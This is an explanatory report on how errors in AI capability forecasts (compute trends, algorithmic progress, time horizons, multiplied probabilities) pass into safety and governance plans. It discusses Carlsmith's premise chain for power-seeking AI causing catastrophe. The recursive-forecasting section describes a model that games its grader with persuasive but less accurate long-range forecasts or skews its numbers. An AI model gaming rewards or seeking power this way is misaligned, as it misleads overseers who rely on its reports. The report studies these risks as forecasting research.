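# How Errors in AI Capability Forecasts Carry Over into Safety and Governance Plans

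## What safety and governance plans take from forecasts

AI capability forecasts are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do by a future date, and of the computing power and research progress that will get them there. Governments use them to decide which developers a law should cover and when its duties should begin. AI companies use them to judge how early they must start work on security and safeguards. Both have to plan before the systems exist, because setting up a regulator or securing a data centre takes months or years. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) observes that people trying to govern AI often lack the information to tell when they need to intervene, and lists predicting future developments among the field's open technical problems.

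Most of these forecasts rest on other forecasts. An estimate of when AI could run a serious cyberattack on its own usually depends on an estimate of how much computing power developers will have, which in turn depends on estimates of chip production and spending. An error in an early estimate can carry over into every later one, and then into the plan.

### From chips to deadlines

Safety and governance plans draw first on forecasts of chip supply and spending. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Developers use some of these chips for training, in which a model learns from data, and they measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as 1.5 × 2.3. A model's training compute is the total number of these steps.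 Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, much faster than chip sales are growing now. This is partly because the top companies have expanded their computing power faster than the world as a whole, which Epoch AI expects to get harder once they hold a much larger share of the total. Developers have also trained for longer, but Epoch AI thinks runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and the trend would reach that limit around 2027. Extending the fivefold trend therefore assumes that developers will find a way around both limits. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of roughly 3,000-fold growth by 2030 if the trend continues, and 125-fold as what forecasts suggest is possible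 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. The choice between these figures changes a planner's input by a factor of 24.

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Bengio and colleagues cite studies that suggest this requirement falls by a factor of three each year, but cannot rule out a factor anywhere from two to six. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold in one year and 225-fold in two. If algorithms instead became two or six times as efficient each year, the two-year growth would be 100-fold or 900-fold.

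The link between effective compute and capability is looser. Scaling laws, the observed regularities that link compute to performance, hold for technical scores, but particular skills can appear suddenly. For instance, models became abruptly better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed the time horizon to express ability in a unit that people can picture. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5's is about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of these measurements. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

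A capability becomes a risk when somebody can do harm with it, which depends on the defences in place as well as on the model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, argues that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on practical barriers to using a new capability as well as on its technical potential.

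Finally, plans take from forecasts the date by which a safeguard must work. Lead time is the time between deciding to build a safeguard, law or institution and having it work. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), defending a model's software against the most capable attackers would probably require years of concerted effort. If it takes two years, and forecasters expect models that need such protection at the end of 2029, a company must start by the end of 2027. If the models arrive a year earlier than forecast, the protection will be a year late even if the company keeps to its schedule.

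*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the problem as τ_AI < τ_response. τ_AI is the typical time between deployments of consequential capability changes, and τ_response is the time people need to assess a change and respond adequately. The inequality can hold without anyone being in danger, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may hold the model back until the response is ready.

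### Four ways to depend on a forecast

The simplest way a plan can depend on a forecast is through a fixed number, such as a compute threshold. This is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, and it is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in several US measures. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that authorities can detect and measure compute, and can keep chips from a user far more easily than data or algorithms. But anyone who sets a threshold is also predicting that the models above it will remain the ones that matter.

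How a compute threshold fails depends on whether the forecast was wrong about training compute or about algorithmic progress. If training compute grows faster than expected, unremarkable models cross the threshold and the regulator has to supervise more developers than it planned for. If algorithms improve faster than expected, developers reach the worrying capability while staying below the threshold. For example, if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, which far more organisations can afford. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) concludes more generally that controlling who can build a capability becomes less feasible as smaller actors become able to train it. Slower progress than forecast causes milder problems. If compute grows slowly, a high threshold may cover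 no developers for years. If algorithms improve slowly, developers above the threshold may bear the cost of duties written for capabilities their models lack.

Under a capability threshold, a safety policy requires stronger measures once a model reaches a stated level of ability. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that such "if-then commitments" rely less on prediction because nobody has to say in which year a model will reach the threshold. They still rely on it partly because states need to know well beforehand who will act, and with what powers, staff and money. If progress outpaces the forecast, the model reaches the threshold while the security work is half finished, and the company must either stop or go back on its policy. If progress lags, the company has paid for protection it does not need yet.

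Someone also has to recognize when a capability threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, even with high access, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic tripwires for a related reason. AI has already passed several milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and none of them alone changed policy dramatically.

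The third thing plans take from forecasts is dates, such as when a law takes effect or when the next evaluation is due. The long-run trend in time horizons was a doubling every six to seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the recent pace at one doubling every 3.6 months. An evaluator who tests once a year would find models handling tasks about 3.3 times as long as at the previous test at the seven-month pace, and about ten times as long at the 3.6-month pace. Sarma and colleagues conclude that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. Slow progress also poses a risk, because a legislature that acts before anyone knows which safeguards work can lock in ineffective ones. Bengio and colleagues weigh this risk against the risk of waiting for conclusive data.

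Proposals to slow AI development also involve dates. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines rules for pacing a leading developer, with the total delay limited so that the leading country stays ahead of its closest rival. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts that lead at four to eight months. A regulator who assumes eight months when the lead is actually four allows too long a delay. The regulator must also commit to a rule before knowing how productive the extra safety research will be.

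Finally, planners use forecasts to set the size of a plan, including its staff, its budget and the number of models an institute can test. A time-horizon evaluation at METR involves about 1,000 runs, followed by human review of suspicious results, and typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR's capacity is limited, and in the spring of 2026 the recent models it had not measured included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When progress is faster than an evaluator budgeted for, more models go into use untested. When it is slower, the money could have done more good elsewhere, though skilled evaluators are useful on almost any timeline. These losses are hard to compare because people can usually see the harm from too little preparation, but, as Sarma and colleagues note, nobody can count the innovations that premature rules prevented.

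### Three errors that look alike

A plan can turn out to be badly timed because the forecaster was wrong, because someone mismeasured what AI could do at the start, or because planners misused a sound forecast. People tend to blame the forecast in all three cases.

One episode from 2026 shows how hard it is to tell a bad forecast from a bad measurement. In January Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Weeks later METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for its predecessor. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval on METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had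 few tasks long enough to test such a model. In November Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, which is close to Cotra's January median if the two sets are comparable at all.

Measurement errors have several causes. METR corrected a statistical mistake in its time horizon estimates in March 2026, and warned in May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

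A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. If the doubling time is steady, a forecaster who has the trend exactly right but the starting point wrong by that factor will miss the date of a milestone by about eight months if the doubling time is seven months, or about four months if it is 3.6 months.

The starting point may be further off than that. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the faster pace. Naam argues that the gap is also widening. If so, a fixed correction to the starting point would not repair the forecast. The comparison can be challenged on its choice of capability index and because some of the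 real tasks may have been impossible.

Planners can also misuse an accurate number. In a January note on the limits of the time horizon, one of the measure's creators at METR (2026) listed common misreadings. A four-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for four hours. It also does not mean that a manager can safely hand the model every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The figure does not transfer between fields either. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, so a regulator who took the software figure as a measure of AI in general would be misled.

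Britain's preparations for a pandemic are an older example. An influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and a pandemic did come. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the preparations failed because they did not allow for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. The planners had prepared too narrowly for one kind of pandemic, so a better estimate of the chance of a pandemic would not have helped.

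### What the evidence can establish

Given assumptions about how linked forecasts depend on each other, mathematics can show whether an error grows or shrinks as it passes from one to the next. Measuring the actual size of the errors requires scored forecasts, which compare dated predictions with outcomes. These are still scarce for the most advanced capabilities, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Extending a measured trend into the future assumes that whatever drove it will persist.

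Timeline models combine the trends and show which assumptions matter most. According to the January METR note, changing a single parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, for which there is little data, can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050. Case studies of laws and company policies show what people did when a forecast failed, but the cases are few and nobody can rerun them with a better forecast. Decision analysis compares plans across many possible futures. Its rankings depend on which futures the analyst includes and how much weight they give to acting too early and too late.

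## How errors combine when one forecast feeds another

A chained forecast takes other forecasts as inputs, and its inherited error is the part of its error that comes from them. In a simple case, a forecaster estimates when a capability will arrive from how much more computing power it needs. Suppose it will need 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best models, which is three orders of magnitude, or three factors of ten. A forecaster who measures training compute and algorithmic gains in orders of magnitude can add them rather than multiply them. If the capability needs G more orders of magnitude and effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, it arrives in T = G/g years.

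### From a compute gap to a date

Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, slightly less than the current fivefold trend, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Those rates are 0.65 and 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, so their sum, g, is about 1.13, and a gap of three orders of magnitude takes about 2.7 years to close.

But estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The threefold figure is based on models released up to 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates up to 60-fold for more recent models. The table gives the arrival time in years for each rate, assuming training compute still grows 4.5-fold.

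| Algorithmic progress per year | g | G = 2 | G = 3 | G = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.13 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 10-fold | 1.65 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 60-fold | 2.43 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The 60-fold rate describes how fast developers can match a level that somebody has already reached, so it may be too high for a capability that no model has yet.

An error in G moves the date by the same amount however distant the milestone is. In the top row, an error of one order of magnitude moves it by about 11 months. An error in g matters more the more distant the milestone is. Assuming threefold algorithmic progress when the true rate is tenfold makes a forecast about three months too late if the gap is one order of magnitude, and 20 months too late if it is six. Long-range forecasts therefore depend mostly on an accurate growth rate. Epoch AI gives the example of Ajeya Cotra's earlier "bioanchors"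 model, which originally had a median date of around 2050 for human-level AI. That date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress.

Overestimating g also shifts the date more than underestimating it by the same amount. If the estimate is 1.13 and g turns out to be 1.53, a gap of three closes eight months early, but if g turns out to be 0.73, the gap closes almost a year and a half late. So a forecaster who thinks growth is as likely to exceed the estimate as to fall short of it should still expect the range of possible dates to extend further on the late side.

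The formula also treats g as constant, although training runs may soon stop getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year. If that growth ended a year from now and no other source of compute growth made up for it, training compute would then grow 3.2-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. The capability in the example would arrive after 2.9 years, about three months later than the formula gives.

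### When errors add up and when they cancel

Real forecasts usually have more than two inputs. For example, a forecast might chain together four estimates: the number of chips that manufacturers produce, the share that the leading developer gets, the gains from better algorithms, and the effective compute that the capability needs. Suppose each estimate has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical error) of 0.3 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of two.

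If the four errors of 0.3 orders of magnitude are independent, some will probably be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. Their squares add, so the total is √(4 × 0.3²) = 0.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about four. If the errors all move together, nothing cancels and the total is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. When effective compute grows by 1.13 orders of magnitude a year, the typical error in the date is about six months in the first case and 13 months in the second.

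*Hidden Triangles of Uncertainty Analysis* (Peters, 2025) treats two standard deviations as sides of a triangle and their combined uncertainty as the third side. The angle between the two sides depends on the correlation between the errors, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely they move together. If the errors are independent, the sides meet at a right angle and Pythagoras' theorem gives the combined uncertainty. At a correlation of 1, the sides lie end to end and their lengths add. At −1, one side folds back over the other, so the combined uncertainty is the difference between their lengths.

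Most real cases lie in between. For the four links, the total is 0.3 × √(4 + 12ρ), where ρ is the correlation between each pair. The US Government Accountability Office notes in its cost-estimating guide that a handbook for American defence and space programmes recommends a default of 0.3 for ρ. With that value, the total is a factor of nearly seven. Even a correlation that sounds modest therefore removes much of the protection a forecaster might expect from having several inputs.

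GAO explains that errors move together because one cause often affects several parts of an estimate. If a contractor's workers are less productive than expected, every part they make will probably cost more. Errors in AI forecasts share causes too. If investors lost confidence in AI, developers would buy fewer chips and probably also run fewer experiments and hire fewer researchers, so algorithmic progress could slow at the same time.

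Another reason to expect this is that some algorithmic improvements work better in larger training runs. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing a modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ FLOP of training compute, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The experiments were tiny by today's standards, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds at the largest scales. If it does, part of what people measure as algorithmic progress is a result of growing compute.

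The effect on a forecast could be large. Suppose training compute grows only 2.1-fold a year, which is half the expected rate in orders of magnitude. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, a gap of three orders of magnitude takes 3.7 years to close instead of 2.7. If algorithmic progress also falls to half its rate, the gap takes 5.3 years to close.

Other errors cancel. Someone who underestimates how much compute recent models took will also underestimate the growth of training compute, and will overestimate algorithmic progress because the models seem to have reached their level of capability with little compute. Epoch AI points out that compute is undercounted when developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, because the usual count leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. The two mistakes roughly offset each other in g, so the forecast date may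 still be about right, but a compute threshold can be wrong because it depends on how much of the progress came from compute.

Breaking a forecast into more parts can make it look more certain without removing the errors the parts share. An analyst who is unsure of a total by 40% might divide it into 16 equal parts, each uncertain by 40%, and treat their errors as independent. The calculated uncertainty of the total then falls to 10%, though the analyst has learned nothing new. In *Spread Thin*, Koellner (2023) warns cost estimators about this effect, which is easy to miss when a computer simulation adds the parts.

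Correlation between errors matters most for people who plan for bad cases. GAO simulated the cost of an illustrative programme to buy 32 drones, first with independent errors and then with a correlation of 0.9 between related parts. The median cost barely changed, from $2.611 billion to $2.612 billion. The 80th percentile, the amount that the cost has an 80% chance of not exceeding, rose by $24 million. Similarly, two AI forecasts can have the same median date for a capability but quite different chances that it arrives two years earlier.

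Each forecast in the chain may also start with too narrow an uncertainty range. According to GAO, studies have found that experts identify at best 70% of the possible range. One remedy it describes is to treat an expert's lowest and highest values as the 15th and 85th percentiles, which leaves room for outcomes outside that range.

### Adding up the most likely steps

The way a forecaster combines steps can also bias the result in one direction, whether or not the errors in the steps are independent. Many forecasts describe a sequence, such as an AI that can write code, then one that can run experiments, then one that can direct research. If the forecaster adds up the most likely duration of each step, the total will usually be too short, because a step can take far longer than expected but cannot take less than zero time.

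Suppose there are three steps, each with a median duration of one year. Each duration follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its natural logarithm follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.8. Each step then has about a two-thirds chance of taking between five months and 2.2 years. The most likely duration, or mode, is e^(−0.64), about 0.53 years. The mean is e^(0.32), about 1.38 years, because occasional very long delays pull it up.

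The three modes add up to 1.6 years. The three means add up to 4.1 years, which is the mean of the total whether or not the steps are correlated. If the steps are independent, the median total is roughly 3.6 years, and the chance of finishing within 1.6 years is well under one in ten. If a common cause speeds up or slows down all three together, that chance rises to about one in five, and the median falls to three years.

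The same thing happens in the drone programme in GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*. The most likely costs of the parts add up to $2.47 billion, but the simulation gives only about a 15% chance that this will be enough, and its median total is $2.61 billion. Most of the difference comes from software, which could cost about $17 million more per drone than its most likely cost but only about $3 million less.

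If breakthroughs have to happen one after another, an AI scenario in which each takes its most likely time will tend to predict events too early. If they can happen in parallel, the forecast depends on whether the capability needs all of them or only one. With three independent steps that each have a 50% chance of finishing within a year, the chance that all three finish in time is one in eight, and the chance that at least one does is seven in eight. A forecaster who mistakes alternative routes for required steps will predict the capability much too late.

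### Multiplying many probabilities

Forecasters also estimate the chance that something will happen at all by listing the stages that lead to it, giving each a probability and multiplying the probabilities. For three stages, the rule is P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). The rule is exact only if each later probability is conditional, meaning that the forecaster estimates it assuming the earlier stages have happened.

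Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued in a 2016 Facebook post that people who estimate the chance of an event by multiplying the probabilities of its stages usually get answers that are far too low. He named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of passing each. Once Trump had passed the first four, those estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while his chance on prediction markets was 74%.

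Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably not imagined how strong a candidate would look after winning the early stages. He argued that even people who know they need conditional probabilities rarely change their minds as much when they imagine a surprising event as they would if it happened. He also thought that people overlook other routes to the same result and avoid probabilities close to 100%. The error from avoiding high probabilities grows with the number of stages. Ten stages that each have a 95% chance give 60% overall, but a cautious forecaster who puts each at 80% gets 11%.

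Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this method to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI that seeks power against people's wishes. The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what gaining power would achieve. It has six premises, each conditional on the ones before:

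- Building such systems becomes possible and affordable: 65%.
- There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
- Systems that would not seek power in this way are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use: 40%.
- Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
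- That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product of the six premises' probabilities is about 5%. Carlsmith knew of Yudkowsky's objection and tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gave about 5%. As he admitted, this is a fairly weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He also accepted that a catastrophe could happen without all the premises being true, and would have added a percentage point or two for that. He responded to the objection by arguing that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some events do need many conditions.

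The bigger problem with Carlsmith's 5% figure is its sensitivity to the probabilities assigned to the premises. Using low and high values for them, Carlsmith got results from about 1% to about 40%. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the product from 5% to 12%. A forecaster who is slightly too optimistic about AI in general could easily be wrong by that much on all five, so shared errors matter here too. By May 2022, Carlsmith's own estimate had risen to over 10%.

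In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities to estimate the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They took this to require an AI that costs under $25 an hour to run. Five of the probabilities were for developing the necessary algorithms (60%), making AI learn faster than humans (40%), getting the running cost below $25 an hour (16%), making cheap robots (60%) and massively increasing chip and power production (46%). The other five were for avoiding derailment by regulation (70%), delays caused by AI itself (90%), wars (70%), pandemics (90%) and economic depressions (95%). The product is 0.4%.

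The lowest of the ten estimates is itself a chained forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the human brain as their best guide to how much computation such an AI would need, but thought there was a 20% chance that the true figure was more than four orders of magnitude away from the brain's. They put today's hardware about five orders of magnitude behind the brain in cost efficiency, and expected it to improve by at most two in 15 years. That leaves a gap of at least three or so orders of magnitude, which would close only if the AI needed far less computation than a brain does.

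They conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, but denied making the mistakes Yudkowsky described. Their estimate for chip production, for example, assumed that the earlier stages had succeeded, and was well above what they would have given otherwise. They also thought regulation and war would be more likely in a world close to such AI. So assuming earlier success does not always raise the later probabilities.

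It is hard to estimate the probability of each stage consistently on the assumption that the earlier stages have succeeded. A world that has already expanded chip production on the scale the forecast requires would probably have built factories in many places, so a war over Taiwan would reduce the supply less than it would today. The final probability is also very sensitive to small errors shared across the stages. Halving the chance of failure at each of the ten stages raises it from 0.4% to 12%.

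Properly conditional probabilities answer the mathematical part of Yudkowsky's objection, but there is little evidence on how well people estimate them. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics Yudkowsky had also criticised, replied that his probabilities had always been conditional and that he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. In the discussion that followed, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

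An older finding points the other way. In a 1974 passage that Farnam Street quotes, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. They start from the probability of a single stage and do not adjust it far enough. Seven stages at 90% each give 48%, which is much lower than most people would guess. Someone who refuses to multiply may therefore overestimate the combined probability.

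*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing alternative routes to an outcome can also push an estimate too high. If something can happen in ten independent ways, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one is 18%. A forecaster who finds 2% uncomfortably low and writes 10% for each will get 65%. Since long lists can distort an estimate in either direction, it is worth trying a shorter list, as Carlsmith did, to see whether the answer changes.

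### When AI speeds up AI research

So far the growth rate has not depended on how capable AI already is. If AI does more and more of the research that improves AI, then progress speeds up further progress, and an early error in the forecast affects every later part of it.

Epoch AI describes this with a number called the returns to software research, r. If doubling the total research effort put into AI software doubles the software's efficiency, r is 1; if it quadruples the efficiency, r is 2. Suppose AI does all the research and the pace of research is proportional to the software's efficiency. If E is the total effort so far, efficiency is Eʳ and E grows at the rate dE/dt = Eʳ.

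When r is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, which people call a software intelligence explosion. The table shows the equation's results for three values of r. One period is the time it would take to double the total effort if research continued at its starting pace.

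| r | Efficiency gain after 1 period | Efficiency gain after 4 periods | Periods until a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.1-fold | 10-fold | 23 |
| 1.0 | 2.7-fold | 55-fold | 6.9 |
| 1.2 | 3.8-fold | about 15,600-fold | 3.4 |

After one period the three cases are still fairly close, and people measure algorithmic progress so roughly that it would be hard to tell which one was happening. After four periods they are more than three orders of magnitude apart. Without feedback, a growth rate 20% too high or too low would move the date of a 1,000-fold gain by roughly 20%. With feedback, a 20% error in r can halve the time or more than triple it. When r is 1.2, the equation gives infinite efficiency after five periods, which is impossible, so a shortage of chips or some other limit would have to slow growth before then.

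Feedback also changes which errors matter. With r at 1.2, the first tenfold gain takes 1.6 periods and the fourth takes half a period. As progress speeds up, misjudging how much of it a capability needs has less effect on when the capability arrives, but being late with a safeguard matters much more. If a safeguard due at the 1,000-fold mark arrives half a period late, software will have improved by a further 7% with r at 0.8, by 65% with r at 1, and tenfold with r at 1.2.

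Nobody knows whether r is above or below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides, and according to Epoch AI they contain errors carried over from the measurements of algorithmic progress they are based on. Some assume threefold progress a year, and replacing that with tenfold would raise r several times over. But the estimates also credit researchers with gains that may have come from larger training runs, and correcting that would lower r. In its article, Epoch AI leans against an explosion because it expects a shortage of compute to hold research back, but it still gives about a 15% chance to roughly five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

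## Forecasting later forecasts, and limits on the error passed along

Forecasters usually revise a long-range forecast several times before they learn the answer. These revisions form a chain in which every link is an estimate of the same thing, unlike the chain from chips to compute to capability. If forecasters could predict their own next estimate with little bias, they could build a long-range forecast out of short-range ones and check each one soon after making it.

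In 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed getting long-range forecasts from AI models in this way. Arun's *Recursive forecasting* starts from a weakness in how developers train models. A developer can reward a one-month forecast for accuracy, because the outcome is known soon enough. If a question resolves much later, the developer has to reward the forecast immediately, according to how good it looks to a grader. A model that optimises only for near-term reward may then write polished, persuasive long-range forecasts, even if it could have made more accurate ones.

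### The election example

Arun imagines a model called Requiem that forecasts events up to a month ahead better than the best human forecasters do. On 7 August 2032, its users want to know who will win a presidential election on 7 November. They ask it a different question each month instead of asking directly. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

| Date | What the users ask | Answer | What they compare it with |
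|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | What will you forecast in September about your October forecast? | 60% | The September answer, 66% |
| 7 September | What will you forecast in October? | 66% | The October answer, 58% |
| 7 October | Will this candidate win? | 58% | The result |

Requiem never has to wait more than a month for its reward, and only the reward for its October answer depends directly on the result. Arun argues that honest forecasting is still the best strategy in August. If Requiem can foresee a mistake it would make in October, it should also be able to see the mistake in October. It will then have a reason to avoid it, because the users will compare that answer with the result. This assumes that Requiem is at least as good at finding its mistakes in October as in August. The users would explain this reasoning to Requiem, so the method might work before any training.

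The method closely resembles temporal difference learning, a standard way of training a program to predict rewards that arrive late. The program keeps an estimate of how good each situation is, and after each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current situation and s′ is the next one. V(s) and V(s′) are the program's estimates of their value, and r is any reward it receives between s and s′. The discount rate γ sets how much later rewards count, and the learning rate α sets how much of the error the program corrects with each update. The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old value of V(s).

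In the election example, s is 7 August, s′ is 7 September, V(s) is 0.60 and V(s′) is 0.66. The election has not yet produced a reward, so r is 0, and γ is 1 because nothing is discounted. If α is 0.1, the August estimate rises to 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.606. At the last step, the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) replaces the next forecast. Over many questions, what the model learns from results passes back from the October forecasts to the September and August ones. Temporal difference learning is meant to make a program better at predicting, whereas Arun mainly wants to give a model an incentive to forecast as well as it already can.

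### How much bias can build up

Let F₁, F₂ and F₃ be the August, September and October forecasts, and let X be the result. E₁ is the best possible expectation given what is known in August, and E₂ and E₃ are the same for the later months. Each forecast equals the expected value of the next one plus a bias, b:

- F₃ = E₃[X] + b₃
- F₂ = E₂[F₃] + b₂
- F₁ = E₁[F₂] + b₁

The best expectation today of a better-informed expectation next month is just today's expectation. Substituting each line into the next therefore gives

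F₁ = E₁[X] + b₁ + E₁[b₂] + E₁[b₃].

The total bias of the first forecast is its own bias plus the expected biases of the later ones. If each bias is at most e in either direction, a chain of N links has a total bias of at most N × e. With three links and a bias of up to 2 percentage points in each, the August forecast can be off by at most 6 points, so if the best possible forecast is 50%, Requiem will give between 44% and 56%. It reaches those extremes only if all three biases are 2 points in the same direction, whereas biases of +2, −2 and +2 add up to 2 points.

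The limit gets looser as the chain gets longer. Twelve monthly links, each with a bias of up to 2 points, could add up to 24 points of error, so keeping the limit at 6 points would require a bias of no more than half a point per link.

Random mistakes matter less here than in a chain of different inputs. Suppose the October forecast is equally likely to be 5 points too high or too low, and nobody can tell in August which it will be. Its expected error is then zero, so the mistake does not shift the August forecast. But random movement makes bias harder to find. If forecasts typically change by 10 points from one month to the next, it takes about 100 independent comparisons for a 2-point bias to be twice its standard error.

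The N × e limit also assumes that each link passes on the error it receives unchanged. This is true when every forecast concerns the same probability, but not when one forecast feeds into a different calculation. If each link multiplies the error it inherits by L, the total for three links is b₁ + L·b₂ + L²·b₃. With biases of 2 units each, the total is 9.5 units if L is 1.5, and 3.5 if L is 0.5. If L is 0.5, the total stays below 4 units however long the chain is. Whether the links enlarge errors can therefore matter more than the number of links.

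### Errors that enter once and errors that enter at every link

Arun points out that some errors enter a chain of forecasts only once. If Requiem is bad at forecasting elections, its October forecast may be 5 points off. The August and September forecasts only have to predict the October one, so they repeat its 5-point error, and adding more links to the chain doesn't increase it.

Other errors are added repeatedly. If Requiem overestimates its next forecast by 2 points each time, it will add 2 points in September and another 2 in August. Optimism adds its bias once if the model tends to predict a good final outcome, but every time if the model tends to give a high number whenever it is asked.

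Training should reduce the repeated errors, because a forecast that is always 2 points above the next one earns less reward. Bias can build up more over a longer chain, but training also has more chances to correct it. The amount of correction depends on the strength of the initial bias and the efficiency of the training.

The rule used to score and reward forecasts also matters. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so higher is better. The 80% forecast scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A 99.9% forecast that turns out wrong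 scores −6.9, whereas a Brier score cannot exceed 1. Under both rules, forecasters who care only about their score do best on average by reporting the probability they believe.

In a footnote, Arun considers a model that also has a preference for high or low numbers. It chooses its answer p to maximise its expected reward plus c × k × p, where c is the direction of the preference and k is its strength for that question. Let m be the forecast that the model honestly expects to give next. With the Brier score as the reward, taking the derivative and setting it to zero gives

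p = m + ck/2.

Every link adds the same amount, so the bias grows linearly. With the log score, the same step gives

p = m + ck × p(1 − p).

When p is small, this is close to p = m/(1 − ck), so every link multiplies the forecast by the same factor and the bias grows exponentially. The growth slows once p is no longer small.

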